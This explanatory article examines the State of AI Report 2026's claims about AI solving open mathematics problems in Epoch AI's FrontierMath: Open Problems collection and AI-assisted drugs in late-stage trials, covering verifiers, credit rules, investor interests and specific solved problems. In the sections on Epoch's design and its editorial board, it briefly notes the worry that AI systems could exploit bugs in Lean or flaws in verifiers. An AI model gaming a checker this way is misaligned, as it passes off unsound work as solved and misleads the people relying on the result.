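# AI in mathematics and drug discovery in the State of AI Report 2026

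## What does the report claim about mathematics and drugs?

The *State of AI Report* is a yearly survey of artificial intelligence by Nathan Benaich, who invests in AI companies through his venture capital firm, Air Street Capital. The ninth edition, *State of AI Report 2026* (2026), claims that AI is solving mathematical problems that professional researchers had been unable to solve, and that drugs AI helped to discover are reaching late-stage human trials.

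Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, keeps a collection of unsolved mathematics problems called FrontierMath: Open Problems. Benaich reports nine solutions to these problems. AI found four of them autonomously, meaning that the core ideas came from AI and nobody steered the mathematics. People and AI found the other five together.

The report names three experimental drugs. Generate:Biomedicines is recruiting patients for a Phase 3 trial of GB-0895 for severe asthma. Phase 3 is the last stage of trials before a company seeks approval. Insilico is also recruiting for Phase 3, with rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. Enveda's ENV-294, for eczema and asthma, is entering Phase 2b, where companies usually work out the dose.

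Benaich released the edition on 8 October 2026 with a launch essay, also posted on his newsletter as *The State of AI Report 2026* (2026). The full report has 244 slides, according to PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a detailed summary from a Korean community of AI developers. A companion website groups the slides under nine topics. The science page is headlined "AI-assisted drug discovery is reaching Phase 3", and PyTorchKR picked out the two Phase 3 drugs as its leading figure. Some charts on the website are older than the final slides, and PyTorchKR cites the trial stage of ENV-294 as an example of the mismatch. The launch essay gives that stage as Phase 2b.

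Benaich trained as a biologist, which is relevant to the drug evidence. MIT Technology Review's *Nathan Benaich*, a speaker biography, lists a doctorate in cancer biology from the University of Cambridge, and he traces his interest in AI to that research in the early 2010s. In mathematics he relies on Epoch AI's count. He wrote the 2018 to 2022 editions with Ian Hogarth and has been the sole author since 2023.

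### Open problems, proofs and constructions

An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question with no published solution. Generations of mathematicians have tried and failed to solve some open problems, while others interest only a few specialists who have never spent much time on them. A count of solved problems therefore can't establish Benaich's claim that these nine "resisted professional researchers", which depends on which problems they are and how hard people had tried to solve them.

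Mathematicians can settle an open problem with a proof or, for some questions, with a construction. A proof is a chain of logical steps from accepted assumptions to the statement in question, and it can cover infinitely many cases at once. For example, Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes, which no finite list of primes could show. A construction is a specific object with the required properties, such as a network, a set of numbers or an algorithm. Producing one shows that such an object exists. A construction can also refute a general claim, in which case mathematicians call it a counterexample.

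The State of AI Report's essay *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?*, on the site that accompanies the survey, gives a good example of a construction, a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square grids of sixteen numbers). Each of the sixteen entries in the answer is a sum of four products, so the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is also a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method to the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, found a scheme for matrices of complex numbers that needs only 48, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years.

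Checking the scheme is routine. A program expands the 48 products, combines them as the scheme prescribes and compares the result, term by term, with the sixteen sums that define the correct answer. The scheme is correct if every term matches and wrong otherwise, regardless of how AlphaEvolve found it. Showing that no scheme of this kind can manage with 47 products would require a proof, because no single example can establish a claim about every possible scheme.

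Proofs take more work to check than constructions. Traditionally, another mathematician reads every step. Mathematicians can also write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, to produce a Lean certificate. Epoch AI avoids much of this work by choosing problems for which it can write a verifier, a program that tests whether a proposed solution is correct. Verifiers suit constructions better than proofs, so any count taken from the collection overrepresents problems that ask for constructions.

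### What the trial phases test

Medicine has no equivalent of a verifier. Air Street Press' *Can AI discover new science?*, an essay from Benaich's newsletter, draws the same contrast between fields that have clean ways of checking an AI system's output and biology and medicine, which do not. Even if a laboratory confirms a model's prediction that a molecule will bind to its target, the drug may still do nothing for patients or harm them. Companies find out by testing the drug in people, in stages.

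The sizes and lengths below are rough guides for ordinary drugs. Trials in rare diseases are often smaller.

| Phase | Main question | Typical size | Typical length | Drugs Benaich names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the drug safe enough to continue, and at what doses? | 20 to 100 people | Several months | None |
| 2a | Are there early signs of an effect in patients? | Dozens to about a hundred | Several months to two years | None |
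| 2b | Which dose gives the best balance of benefit and harm? | About a hundred to several hundred | Several months to two years | ENV-294 (entering) |
| 3 | Does the benefit hold up in a large trial meant to support approval? | 300 to 3,000 | One to four years | GB-0895, rentosertib (recruiting) |

ProMarket, an economics publication, describes Phase 2 as the first real test of whether a drug has any effect in patients. Phase 2 trials can be small. Rentosertib's had 71 patients, according to Quartz's *Optimism for AI-powered drug discovery is rising*. With so few people, chance differences between the treated and untreated groups can look like a benefit or hide one, which is a large part of why researchers run a bigger trial afterwards. An OpenAI policy paper that argues for using AI to speed up medicine puts the average length of clinical trials at nearly seven and a half years.

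A company running a drug trial must choose an endpoint, the outcome used to judge the drug, before the trial produces its data. In an asthma trial, the endpoint might be the number of severe attacks in a year. A trial records dozens of measurements, and if the company could choose among them afterwards, it could nearly always find one that had improved.

A "recruiting" trial is therefore just beginning. The company judged the earlier results good enough to justify a large and expensive study, and it now has permission to enrol patients. This is no evidence that the drug works in Phase 3, because the trial has yet to report. Benaich calls human trials "of course the ultimate test" and leaves it to them to determine whether the medicines are safe and effective.

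### Facts, opinions and investments

Benaich writes in the first person as an investor and mixes findings with opinions. PyTorchKR found so much opinion in the material that it attributes his judgements to him throughout its summary. PyTorchKR also praises the companion website because nearly every figure there has a note on what it does not measure.

In the passage on science, readers can check the count of nine, its division into four and five, and the trial stages of the three drugs. Benaich also makes several judgements. He interprets the trial stages as a sign that drug discovery with AI is "finally" reaching late-stage trials. He also writes that better predictions of how molecules interact are improving the choice of designs that reach the laboratory. This may well be true, but in the essay he gives no figure for it, only what he has seen at a company he has invested in.

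The phrase "AI-assisted" can also mislead, because Benaich's chart of clinical progress includes drugs according to who develops them, in this case "AI-first" drug discovery companies. Air Street Capital defines an AI-first company as one where advances in AI are the main driver of its product's capabilities and its competitive advantage. Such a company could still own a drug to which AI contributed little, and the chart would leave out a drug that an older pharmaceutical company developed with heavy use of AI. The chart doesn't show how much AI contributed to GB-0895 or rentosertib, which depends on each molecule's history.

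He also welcomes new business models in which companies sell data or software for drug discovery instead of owning drugs. Tempus licenses cancer data for a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model) it is developing with AstraZeneca and Pathos, and GSK's five-year agreement with Noetik includes annual fees for access to models that simulate cells. These deals show that drug companies will pay for AI tools, but not whether the tools produce drugs that work.

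Benaich has a financial interest in the field he describes. His firm, Air Street, invests only in AI-first companies, including in life sciences. In March 2026 it raised a third fund of $232 million, which made it the largest European venture firm run by a single partner, according to Tech.eu's *Nathan Benaich's Air Street raises $232M Fund III* (2026). Benaich presents the *State of AI Report* as independent. His July 2026 reference page, also titled *State of AI Report*, explains that no AI vendor or laboratory sponsors the report, but this does not rule out a stake in the companies it covers.

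In the science passage's one disclosure, Benaich calls Profluent "my portfolio company" and says he has seen its work first hand. Profluent builds AI models for designing proteins such as gene editors. Air Street invested in it again as part of a $106 million financing, according to Air Street Press' *Air Street Capital*, the firm's review of 2025. None of the three drugs comes from Profluent.

In the same review, Benaich lists Enveda, the company developing ENV-294, in his "angel and pre-Air Street portfolio", meaning investments he made personally or before he set up the firm. He writes that Enveda had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion to advance its drugs through trials. An earlier portfolio list from Air Street Capital also puts Enveda under "pre-Air Street". Neither page gives the size of his holding. In the launch essay, he mentions ENV-294 two paragraphs after Profluent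 but doesn't disclose his investment in Enveda.

Air Street has no documented stake in Generate:Biomedicines or Insilico. Neither company appears in the 2025 review or among the examples on Air Street's page about itself. But those lists are incomplete, and four of the firm's eight new investments in 2025 were still unannounced at the time of the review, so it could hold a stake in either company. Air Street lists Recursion and Exscientia, two other AI drug companies, among its portfolio outcomes.

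The holding matters very little for the claims about trial stages, because anyone can check public trial registries to see whether a company is recruiting for Phase 3. It matters more for which drugs the essay selects and emphasizes. ENV-294 is the only one of the three drugs that has not reached Phase 3, and Benaich does not explain in the essay why he chose it over other drugs in the middle stages of testing. The essay should have disclosed the holding where it discussed the drug.

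### The prediction about scientific discovery

Every edition ends with forecasts for the following year, which Benaich grades in the next edition. In 2025 he predicted that open-ended agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps without a fixed script, would make "a meaningful scientific discovery end-to-end", from the hypothesis through experiments and revision to the finished paper.

*Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?*, which predates the grading, contains a strict test for this. The AI system has to drive the work at each stage. People may choose the broad field and provide access to a laboratory, but they may not supply the central idea. The best evidence would be independent reproduction, validation by experts in the field, or acceptance by a serious scientific venue with the agent's role disclosed. AlphaEvolve's matrix scheme is correct and a machine can verify it,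 but it falls just short of the test because people chose the problem, wrote the program that scored the attempts and decided that the answer mattered.

The same reasoning applies to the nine solutions in Epoch AI's collection. People chose the problems and wrote the verifiers, so even a fully autonomous solution would not count as an end-to-end discovery under this test. This doesn't diminish the mathematics, but "autonomous" in the count of nine refers only to solving the problems.

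Benaich graded the prediction "Partial". The reason given in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* is that discoveries had been reported from three systems, but there was no broad agreement on their significance. The systems were one from the company Edison Scientific, Zhejiang University's Qiushi Engine and Google's Gemini Co-Scientist. This reason addresses whether other scientists accepted the results as important, but not who drove the research, which was the other half of the test. The earlier essay had listed Google's AI co-scientist among the systems that work inside a process led by people, and Benaich does not say in his short verdict whether that had changed.

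*Can AI discover new science?* gives an example that helps explain why people disagree over the significance of AI findings. Kosmos, a research system from FutureHouse, reads about 1,500 papers and writes about 42,000 lines of code in a typical twelve-hour run. Independent reviewers judged 79.4% of the claims they examined to be supported by the evidence. The share fell to around 60% for hypotheses that linked different fields, where new findings were most likely. In one study of tumours, the reviewers found many of the individual claims sound but could not agree on whether the overall mechanism was new. Open problems in mathematics avoid most of this disagreement because they were already on record as unsolved.

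"Partial" seems a fair grade, perhaps a slightly generous one. Of the ten predictions from 2025, Benaich graded five as partial, two as hits and three as misses. Across all editions, he has recorded 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, a success rate of 48% if only hits count. He grades his own predictions, but the State of AI Report includes a justification for each grade, so readers can dispute it.

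The report's forecasts about AI drug discovery go back to its first edition in 2018. It predicted that a drug discovered with machine learning would produce positive trial results within a year, but that did not happen. The 2020 edition predicted that a leading AI drug company would go public or sell for more than $1 billion. This came true in 2021, well before the late-stage trials, when Recursion and Exscientia listed on the Nasdaq.

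Benaich made nine forecasts for 2027, none of which concerns a drug trial or a mathematical problem. The forecast closest to scientific discovery is that an autonomous AI team will set its own research agenda and beat human-led research on AI models, given equal time and computing power.

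## When does Epoch AI count a problem as solved by AI?

Epoch AI counts a problem as solved by AI after it has accepted the problem into its collection, a mathematician has confirmed a solution, and Epoch has decided that AI deserves credit for it. Deciding on credit is the hardest part because it depends on who had which idea. Epoch changed its rule for assigning credit on 16 September 2026, about three weeks before Benaich published his count of nine.

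Epoch built the collection because people hear about the mathematics problems AI solved but rarely about comparable ones it failed to solve, which makes its successes hard to put in proportion. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes the collection as a "denominator" for AI's contributions.

### How problems enter the collection

Working mathematicians propose the problems, mostly from their own research. An editorial board of three mathematicians then reviews them for notability, meaning how much a solution would matter to other mathematicians. The members are Thomas Bloom (University of Manchester), Daniel Litt (University of Toronto) and Dan Romik (University of California, Davis). Under the rules in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, every problem must have resisted serious attempts to solve it and fit one of four tiers. The examples below come from the pilot version.

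| Tier | Standard | Example from the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it, but no large research programme treats it as a priority | A network that improves a known bound |
| Solid result | A strong researcher would be happy with it as a typical piece of work, but few people outside the subfield would notice | A family of surfaces with arbitrarily many singular points |
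| Major advance | A typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would learn the outline of the solution | A polynomial whose symmetries form the group M23 |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it | An algorithm that recognises knots with unknotting number one |

A knot has unknotting number one if passing the string through itself once is enough to undo it. When a problem could plausibly fit more than one tier, Epoch leaned towards the lower one because it did not want to downgrade problems after somebody solved them.

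The mathematicians who proposed the pilot problems also estimated how hard they were. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the announcement of the pilot, only two to four people had seriously attempted some problems, while 50 to 100 had attempted others. Epoch also asked how long the best-placed mathematician would need to work full time to have an even chance of success. The answers ranged from one to four weeks up to three to ten years, though the mathematicians generally warned that these guesses might be no better than noise. Benaich's phrase "resisted professional researchers" covers this whole range, so it could describe a problem that three people have tried and a specialist might solve in a month.

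### Why verifiers favour constructions

Each problem requires an answer that a computer can check in reasonable time but could not find by brute-force search. In the simplest cases, the answer is a single object. For M23, the answer to the prompt in Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* must be a polynomial of degree 23 whose whole-number coefficients each have fewer than 100 digits. The verifier only has to test whether that polynomial has the right symmetries.

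Other problems require a construction for every positive integer, and no program can test infinitely many cases. For these, the AI system submits an algorithm. The verifier runs it on selected integers that have no known construction and are too large for a search to succeed. Passing is strong evidence that the algorithm works in general, but it isn't a proof.

Epoch therefore adds a solution to its headline chart only after a mathematician has confirmed it. One problem in the collection, about the 2-adic absolute Galois group, went through this process in July 2026. The newsletter *FrontierMath Gets a Full Proof, AMD Opens the Training Pipeline* (2026) reports that the models' output passed the verifier, but Epoch marked the problem solved only after David Roe and David Turturean had written a full proof from it.

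The need for a verifier also limits which questions can be included. As with the matrix schemes, a program can test an object that somebody has found, but not a claim that no such object exists. In the board's commentary in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Romik gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He writes that a disproof would meet the verifiability criterion but a proof would not.

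Epoch also left out the search for a counterexample, because mathematicians believed that none existed. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the hypothesis on 20 November 2026, working with the company's Claude models (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026). The proof is probably the most famous result AI has contributed to in mathematics, but it fell outside Epoch's collection.

Epoch could have accepted long proofs by asking for them in Lean. It decided against this because Lean still lacks the foundations for many areas of mathematics, and a model might find a good argument but fail to translate it. Epoch also worried that AI systems could exploit undiscovered bugs in Lean. Bloom accepted these reasons but hoped that somebody would also build a well-chosen collection of formal problems. He has since helped to build one, which *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes.

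Epoch's collection favors constructions because of what a verifier can check, and it would be a mistake to read this as a limit on AI. The preference would matter less if AI were mainly good at constructions, but only 78 (21%) of the 372 results OpenAI released in October 2026 were counterexamples, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). This is evidence against Romik's prediction that, for at least a year, AI's breakthroughs would have fairly short proofs and would mostly be counterexamples or rare objects.

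Some of the problems may have no solution that a verifier could accept, because the object does not exist or is too large to check. Epoch roughly guesses that this applies to at least 10% and probably less than 40% of the collection, or between 5 and 20 problems in a collection of 50. If a problem stays unsolved, that is therefore weak evidence that AI lacks the ability to solve it.

### What Epoch has added and removed

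Epoch AI's *AI in math*, an index of its work on the subject, dates the 14-problem pilot to 27 January 2026. Epoch tried GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think on the problems and found little promise. The models could generally solve easier variants with known answers, but on the real problems they sometimes identified the question as open and stopped trying to solve it.

Epoch AI then changed the collection several times, according to its changelog. It added two problems in February and expanded the collection to 50 on 31 July. On the same day it removed two problems because their verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. One was the knot problem, which Epoch had used in January as its example of a breakthrough. The other was to find a surface with many singularities. Epoch had already revised the prompt for that problem in June, when it found a type of answer that the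 verifier couldn't handle. By mid-September it had also dropped a problem about Littlewood-Richardson coefficients because it was no longer confident that any counterexample would be small enough to check.

These removals are reasonable maintenance. Epoch also removed two problems for lack of notability, and those removals are harder to judge because AI had produced solutions to both. Epoch removed one of them on 5 March, after deciding that no solution to it would be publishable in its own right.

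The other was the subject of Epoch's first announcement of an AI solution, in March 2026. It concerned hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points, and asked for larger examples that avoid a certain pattern. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, Will Brian and Paul Larson posed the question in a 2019 paper and failed to solve it then or in several later attempts. Brian proposed it for the collection and placed it in the "moderately interesting" tier himself.

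Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, and Brian confirmed it. He had wondered whether the same approach might work but thought it would be hard to carry out. In Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* he calls the result "an exciting solution to a problem I find very interesting". The solution was not a fluke, because three of the newest models also found it when Epoch gave other models four attempts each. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each succeeded twice and Opus 4.6 once. The older models tested, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking, failed every time.

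Epoch nevertheless removed the problem on 31 July, explaining that it fell below the minimum notability regardless of what the AI's solution looked like. The written standard supports this, since a "moderately interesting" problem has to be at least ten years old and this one dated from 2019. In the pilot, the mathematicians who contributed problems had rated the problems' importance, whereas the editorial board reviewed the expanded collection.

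Still, problems look easier once somebody has solved them, and Epoch had said it wanted to avoid downgrading problems after the fact. The removal made the "denominator" less stable than Epoch intended, but it also made AI's record look weaker, so it isn't evidence that Epoch inflates the count. The problem's page kept the label "Solved (AI)", so counting labels across all the pages gives a higher total than counting only the current collection.

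### What the editorial board doubts

The three board members support the project, but each warns against reading too much into it. Litt says he does not care for some of the problems, although he defers to the specialists who do. He also warns that some verifiers may test something weaker than intended, or have a flaw that a model can exploit. He thinks "human review will still be essential".

Litt also worries about problems that ask for a new record, such as a larger example than anyone has found. A model might beat the record with a new idea or by using more computing power on an old one, and only a study of the solution can show which. Epoch listed this risk in January, among the caveats it published before any problem was solved. If an AI company ran a search suggested by a model on a supercomputer for a month, the result would involve less mathematical insight than the problem's rating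 implied. Epoch also warned that an obscure paper might already contain most of the answer, in which case a model that found it would deserve less credit.

Bloom shares the concern about obscure literature and would find such solutions a little disappointing. He wants to know whether AI can invent new techniques, since its successes up to then had come from combining existing ones. Counting solved problems can't settle this, and Bloom encourages readers to look at the methods and at experts' opinions of them. Even solving every problem in the collection would show only that AI had reached the frontier for "a certain type of question".

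### Who pays and who has access

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, supported the work with a grant. Epoch also sells access to the verifiers and spends the proceeds on the collection, whose main cost is paying mathematicians. Anyone may buy access, but only OpenAI has done so.

The older FrontierMath benchmark is a set of very hard problems with known answers. OpenAI paid for it and has exclusive access to most of it, including all 290 problems in the first three tiers and the solutions to 237 of them, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. But Epoch developed Open Problems independently and is its sole owner. The answers to Open Problems also can't leak, because nobody has them.

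Access to a verifier lets OpenAI test large numbers of candidate solutions automatically, while a researcher without access has to email each one to Epoch and wait. This could help OpenAI's models reach a solution before a competitor's, but it doesn't affect whether a solution is correct. Buyers of verifier access must tell Epoch and the mathematician who proposed the problem when a solution passes, and all of them share the right to publish it.

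Epoch earns money from an AI company and also decides whether AI solved a problem. This arrangement matters more for decisions about credit, which no program can check. Nothing suggests that the payments have affected Epoch's decisions, and it ruled against AI in its most prominent dispute over credit.

### Who gets the credit

Until 16 September, Epoch marked a problem as solved by AI only if AI had worked autonomously. The core ideas had to come "unambiguously" from AI, and Epoch relied mainly on authors' accounts of their own work. It marked every other solution as human, even if AI had done a great deal.

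This rule was hard to apply to the M23 problem. Six mathematicians started working on the problem at a workshop on AI and number theory in late May 2026 and had a paper by 8 August. Huang, Jackson and colleagues (2026) say in the acknowledgments of *The Mathieu group M23 is a Galois group over Q* that they used two Claude models and ChatGPT to search the literature, write code, test hypotheses, rule out approaches and devise computational strategies. AI also helped them check results and proofread, but wrote none of the text. They verified the final results with conventional mathematical software.

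On 11 August Epoch marked the problem as solved by humans. It quoted one author as saying that "the boundaries between the human- and AI-contributed reasoning are not clear" and that drawing a sharp line would probably be impossible. Another had written that some of the key decisions were "clearly mathematical judgments made by the human collaborators". Epoch concluded that AI had not unambiguously supplied the core ideas. It applied its rule correctly, but the label "human" did not show that AI had contributed.

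A day later Epoch considered another problem, a special grid of plus and minus ones called a Hadamard matrix of order 668. Nechita (2026) reports in *New Hadamard matrices* that Alpöge had announced the solution in a post crediting two other people "and of course claude". Epoch provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI and promised to revise the label if the team reported that people had contributed significantly to the core ideas. This is hard to reconcile with the M23 decision, in which Epoch counted uncertainty about the division of work against AI. A rule that depends on authors' accounts will tend to give AI less credit when the authors describe their collaboration carefully.

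The September change added a separate label, "human + AI", for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but did not solve autonomously. Epoch AI had seen several cases in which people actively directed AI through many rounds of work and would probably not have succeeded without it. If an analysis allows only two categories, human or AI, Epoch suggests counting these as AI solutions.

That suggestion has a large effect on the total. Benaich reports four autonomous solutions and five collaborations. Under the old rule, Epoch would have marked the five collaborations as human, leaving four AI solutions, while the new rule gives nine. Benaich prints the split next to the total, so readers can recover either figure. But he uses the numbers to support the sentence "AI is solving mathematical problems", which only the four autonomous solutions support without qualification. The other five are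 evidence for a different but also important claim, that mathematicians who work with AI are solving such problems.

The new label still requires a difficult judgement from Epoch, because deciding whether AI was "instrumental" means guessing what would have happened without it. For M23, there are good arguments on both sides. The problem had defeated mathematicians since the 1980s, and the team solved it in about ten weeks. Kyu-Hwan Lee, a member of the team, said such efficient work "wasn't really possible five years ago" (Chiou, *Mathematicians use AI to find mysterious symmetries, solving decades-old problem*). But the numerical algorithm that Huang and colleagues describe as essential was published in 2014, and software for it had existed since 2019. Other experts could have run it on M23 without a language model. Before the problem was solved, Epoch's survey estimated that an expert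 would need three to twelve months, so the team's speed doesn't show whether AI was instrumental.

Epoch relabelled "several problems" on 16 September, but its changelog doesn't name them. M23 is probably one of them, because the authors' remarks fit the new category much better than the old one. However, the last label the changelog gives M23 by name is "solved by humans".

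## Which nine problems does the report count?

Judging from Epoch AI's records, the nine are probably the eight problems that Epoch named on its collection page in November 2026, plus one that it had already marked as solved that summer. Seven of the nine are certainly solved. The other two, about polynomials with coefficients of plus or minus one and about curves with many rational points, are included here because Epoch names them alongside six solved problems and they bring the total to nine.

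The ninth problem, about the 2-adic numbers, was solved just before Epoch expanded the collection on 31 July, which may be why it isn't among the eight. If Benaich also counted the removed hypergraph problem, which kept its AI label, then one of the nine below would not be in his count.

Benaich's split into four autonomous and five joint solutions helps label the problems. Epoch marks three of them "human + AI" and the 2-adic problem "AI". A model solved a fifth problem, about torsion points, in Epoch's own test, almost certainly autonomously. That leaves two autonomous and two joint solutions among the remaining four. M23 must be joint, because a problem marked as solved by humans wouldn't count at all. The Hadamard matrix is the best candidate for the other joint solution. It came from Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who also worked on the elliptic curves, which Epoch first marked as solved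 by AI and later relabeled "human + AI".

In the table, "probable" marks a label inferred in this way. Six of the nine have confirmed dates, all on or before 8 October, when Benaich published his report. The other three have no confirmed date.

| Problem | Field | Tier | Solved (2026) | People and model | Label | How checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Galois group of the 2-adic numbers | Number theory | Solid result | First answer 9 June, full proof July | David Roe, David Turturean; Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, GPT-5.6 Pro | AI | Verifier, then a written proof |
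| Genus-2 curve with a torsion point of prime order 31 or more | Arithmetic geometry | Moderately interesting | 30 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, using a curve from Edgar Costa and Timo Keller's repository | AI (probable) | Verifier |
| Polynomial with Galois group M23 | Number theory | Major advance | Paper by 8 August | Huang and five colleagues; two Claude models, ChatGPT | Human + AI (probable) | Mathematical software |
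| Hadamard matrix of order 668 | Combinatorics | Unconfirmed | By 12 August | Levent Alpöge, Saul Reynolds-Haertle, "tehwalris"; Claude | AI on 12 August, provisional; now probably human + AI | Direct calculation |
| Elliptic curve of rank 30 or more | Arithmetic geometry | Moderately interesting | 20 August | Levent Alpöge, Ava Howell; internal Claude model | Human + AI | Independent points on the curve |
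| Irrationality of ζ(5) | Number theory | Breakthrough | By 6 October | Epoch names no solvers | Human + AI | Preprint and Lean certificate |
| Core of committee elections | Social choice | Major advance | Unconfirmed, after 7 May | Patrick Becker, Matthias Greger, Dominik Peters; GPT-6 Astra | Human + AI | Written proof |
| Genus-2 curve with more than 642 rational points | Diophantine equations | Moderately interesting | Unconfirmed, after 25 August | Unconfirmed | AI (probable) | Unconfirmed |
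| Littlewood polynomials with large Mahler measure | Number theory | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | AI (probable) | Unconfirmed |

### The Hadamard matrix of order 668

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which every two rows are orthogonal. To test two rows, multiply their entries column by column and add up the products. The rows are orthogonal if the sum is zero, which happens when they agree in exactly half the columns. The order of the matrix is its number of rows. This one has order 4:

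```
      +1  +1  +1  +1
H  =  +1  −1  +1  −1
      +1  +1  −1  −1
      +1  −1  −1  +1
```

For the second and third rows, the sum is (1)(1) + (−1)(1) + (1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. The other five pairs also give zero. Any row multiplied by itself gives 4, because each of the four products is +1.

A single equation covers all of these sums. The transpose of H, written Hᵀ, has the rows of H as its columns. When we multiply H by Hᵀ, the entry in row i and column j is therefore the sum for rows i and j of H:

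```
        4  0  0  0
HHᵀ  =  0  4  0  0   =  4I
        0  0  4  0
        0  0  0  4
```

An n-by-n grid H of +1s and −1s is a Hadamard matrix exactly when HHᵀ = nI, where I is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

Beyond orders 1 and 2, the order has to be a multiple of 4. Flipping the signs of whole columns until the first row is all +1s doesn't affect any of the sums. Every other row must then have +1 in half its columns. Let a be the number of columns in which the second and third rows both have +1. Then there are n/2 − a columns where only the second has +1 and the same number where only the third does. The two rows must also agree in n/2 columns, so both have −1 in another n/2 − a. Adding up all the columns gives a + 3(n/2 − a) = n, so a = n/4. Since a is a whole number, n is a multiple of 4.

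The Hadamard conjecture states that a Hadamard matrix exists for every order that is a multiple of 4. Until August 2026, 668 was the smallest such order for which nobody had found one, according to the reference page *Smallest unsolved instance of the Hadamard conjecture*. None of the standard constructions works for 668. One doubles the order of a smaller Hadamard matrix, but half of 668 is 334, which isn't a multiple of 4. Raymond Paley's two constructions need either 667 or 333 to be a power of a prime, but neither is, since 667 is 23 × 29 and 333 is 9 × 37. Mathematicians had come fairly close by other means, building a grid of order 668 in which the sum for any two different rows is a multiple of 64, though not always zero.

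An ordinary computer can check a proposed matrix of order 668 in about a second. The matrix has 222,778 pairs of rows, and each pair requires 668 multiplications, for a total of about 149 million.

Searching is harder because the grid has 446,224 entries, and the number of ways to fill it has more than 134,000 digits. Researchers reduce this number by requiring a pattern. In one common approach, four rows of 167 signs determine the whole matrix, but that still leaves 2^668 possibilities, a number with 202 digits. It's also hard to improve a nearly correct matrix step by step. Flipping one sign in a correct matrix changes that row's sum against each of the other 667 rows by 2, so a single wrong entry makes 667 pairs of rows fail.

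Alpöge posted the matrix on X. Nechita used a short program on his phone to confirm that every entry was +1 or −1 and that HHᵀ = nI. This check proves the matrix is correct without relying on trust in Anthropic or Claude. Alpöge also announced matrices for all the other missing orders up to 2000, so any counterexample to the conjecture must have an order above that. The team probably had a widely applicable method rather than a lucky result for 668, because it filled so many orders at once.

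Nobody had explained that method when Nechita wrote in August, and he found the lack of explanation the most convincing criticism of the announcement. He guessed that the method combined new ideas, a very strong model, a lot of computing power and software that kept the model working towards an exact solution. How much of the result was due to computing power matters for Benaich's claim because of Epoch's caveat about solutions that rest mainly on it. Mathematicians also hope to learn from a solution how to produce others, which is hard to do from an array of signs alone.

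### A polynomial with Galois group M23

The M23 problem was also to find a single object, but it had much more theory behind it. A polynomial's Galois group consists of the permutations of its roots that preserve every algebraic relation among them with rational coefficients. For example, if r is a root of x³ − 3x + 1, then r² − 2 is another root. A permutation that preserves this relation is determined by where it sends r, so only three of the six permutations of the roots are in the group. The roots of x³ − 2 have no such relation, and all six permutations are in the group.

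The inverse Galois problem is to find, for a given finite group, a polynomial with rational coefficients that has this group as its Galois group. Mathematicians don't know whether one always exists. Among the building blocks of finite groups, 26 belong to no infinite family and are called sporadic groups. M23, named after Émile Mathieu, was the last of these without a known polynomial.

M23 contains 10,200,960 of the roughly 2.6 × 10²² permutations of 23 objects. The Galois group of a typical polynomial of degree 23 contains all of those permutations, not just the ones in M23. The polynomial Epoch wanted therefore had to have very unusual relations among its roots, and trying coefficients at random is a hopeless way to find it.

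Testing a candidate is much easier. Software can factorise the polynomial modulo many primes and check the degrees of the factors. Except at a few primes, a polynomial with group M23 can produce only 12 patterns of degrees, such as one factor of degree 23, or two of degree 11 and one of degree 1, so any other pattern rules the candidate out. Finding only permitted patterns across thousands of primes is strong evidence for M23, and specialised programs can then establish the group exactly.

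Epoch AI had surveyed the problem before anyone solved it. About 100 mathematicians knew it well, five to ten had made a serious attempt, and a solution was expected to be publishable in a strong specialty journal. The survey put the chance that a suitable polynomial existed at 95 to 99%, and rated it fairly likely that a solution would lead to more interesting mathematics. Of the nine problems, this is one of the clearest cases of a question that had "resisted professional researchers". The researchers also deserve more credit here than for the other eight, since Huang and colleagues made key decisions and wrote the paper.

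The result completes the list of sporadic groups, but the inverse Galois problem remains open for infinitely many other finite groups, because a polynomial for M23 doesn't provide polynomials for them.

### The symmetries of the 2-adic numbers

The 2-adic problem is also about Galois groups, but the task is to describe one enormous group. In the 2-adic numbers, two whole numbers are close together if a high power of 2 divides their difference. By this measure 1 is closer to 1,025 than to 2, because 1,025 − 1 = 2¹⁰. Each prime p has its own system of this kind, and number theorists use these systems to study equations one prime at a time.

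The absolute Galois group of a number system combines the symmetries of all polynomials with coefficients in that system. It is infinite, but mathematicians can sometimes describe it with a presentation, a short list of generators and the equations they satisfy. For example, the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle all come from a rotation r and a flip s, with the equations r³ = 1, s² = 1 and sr = r²s. These equations determine how any two of the symmetries combine.

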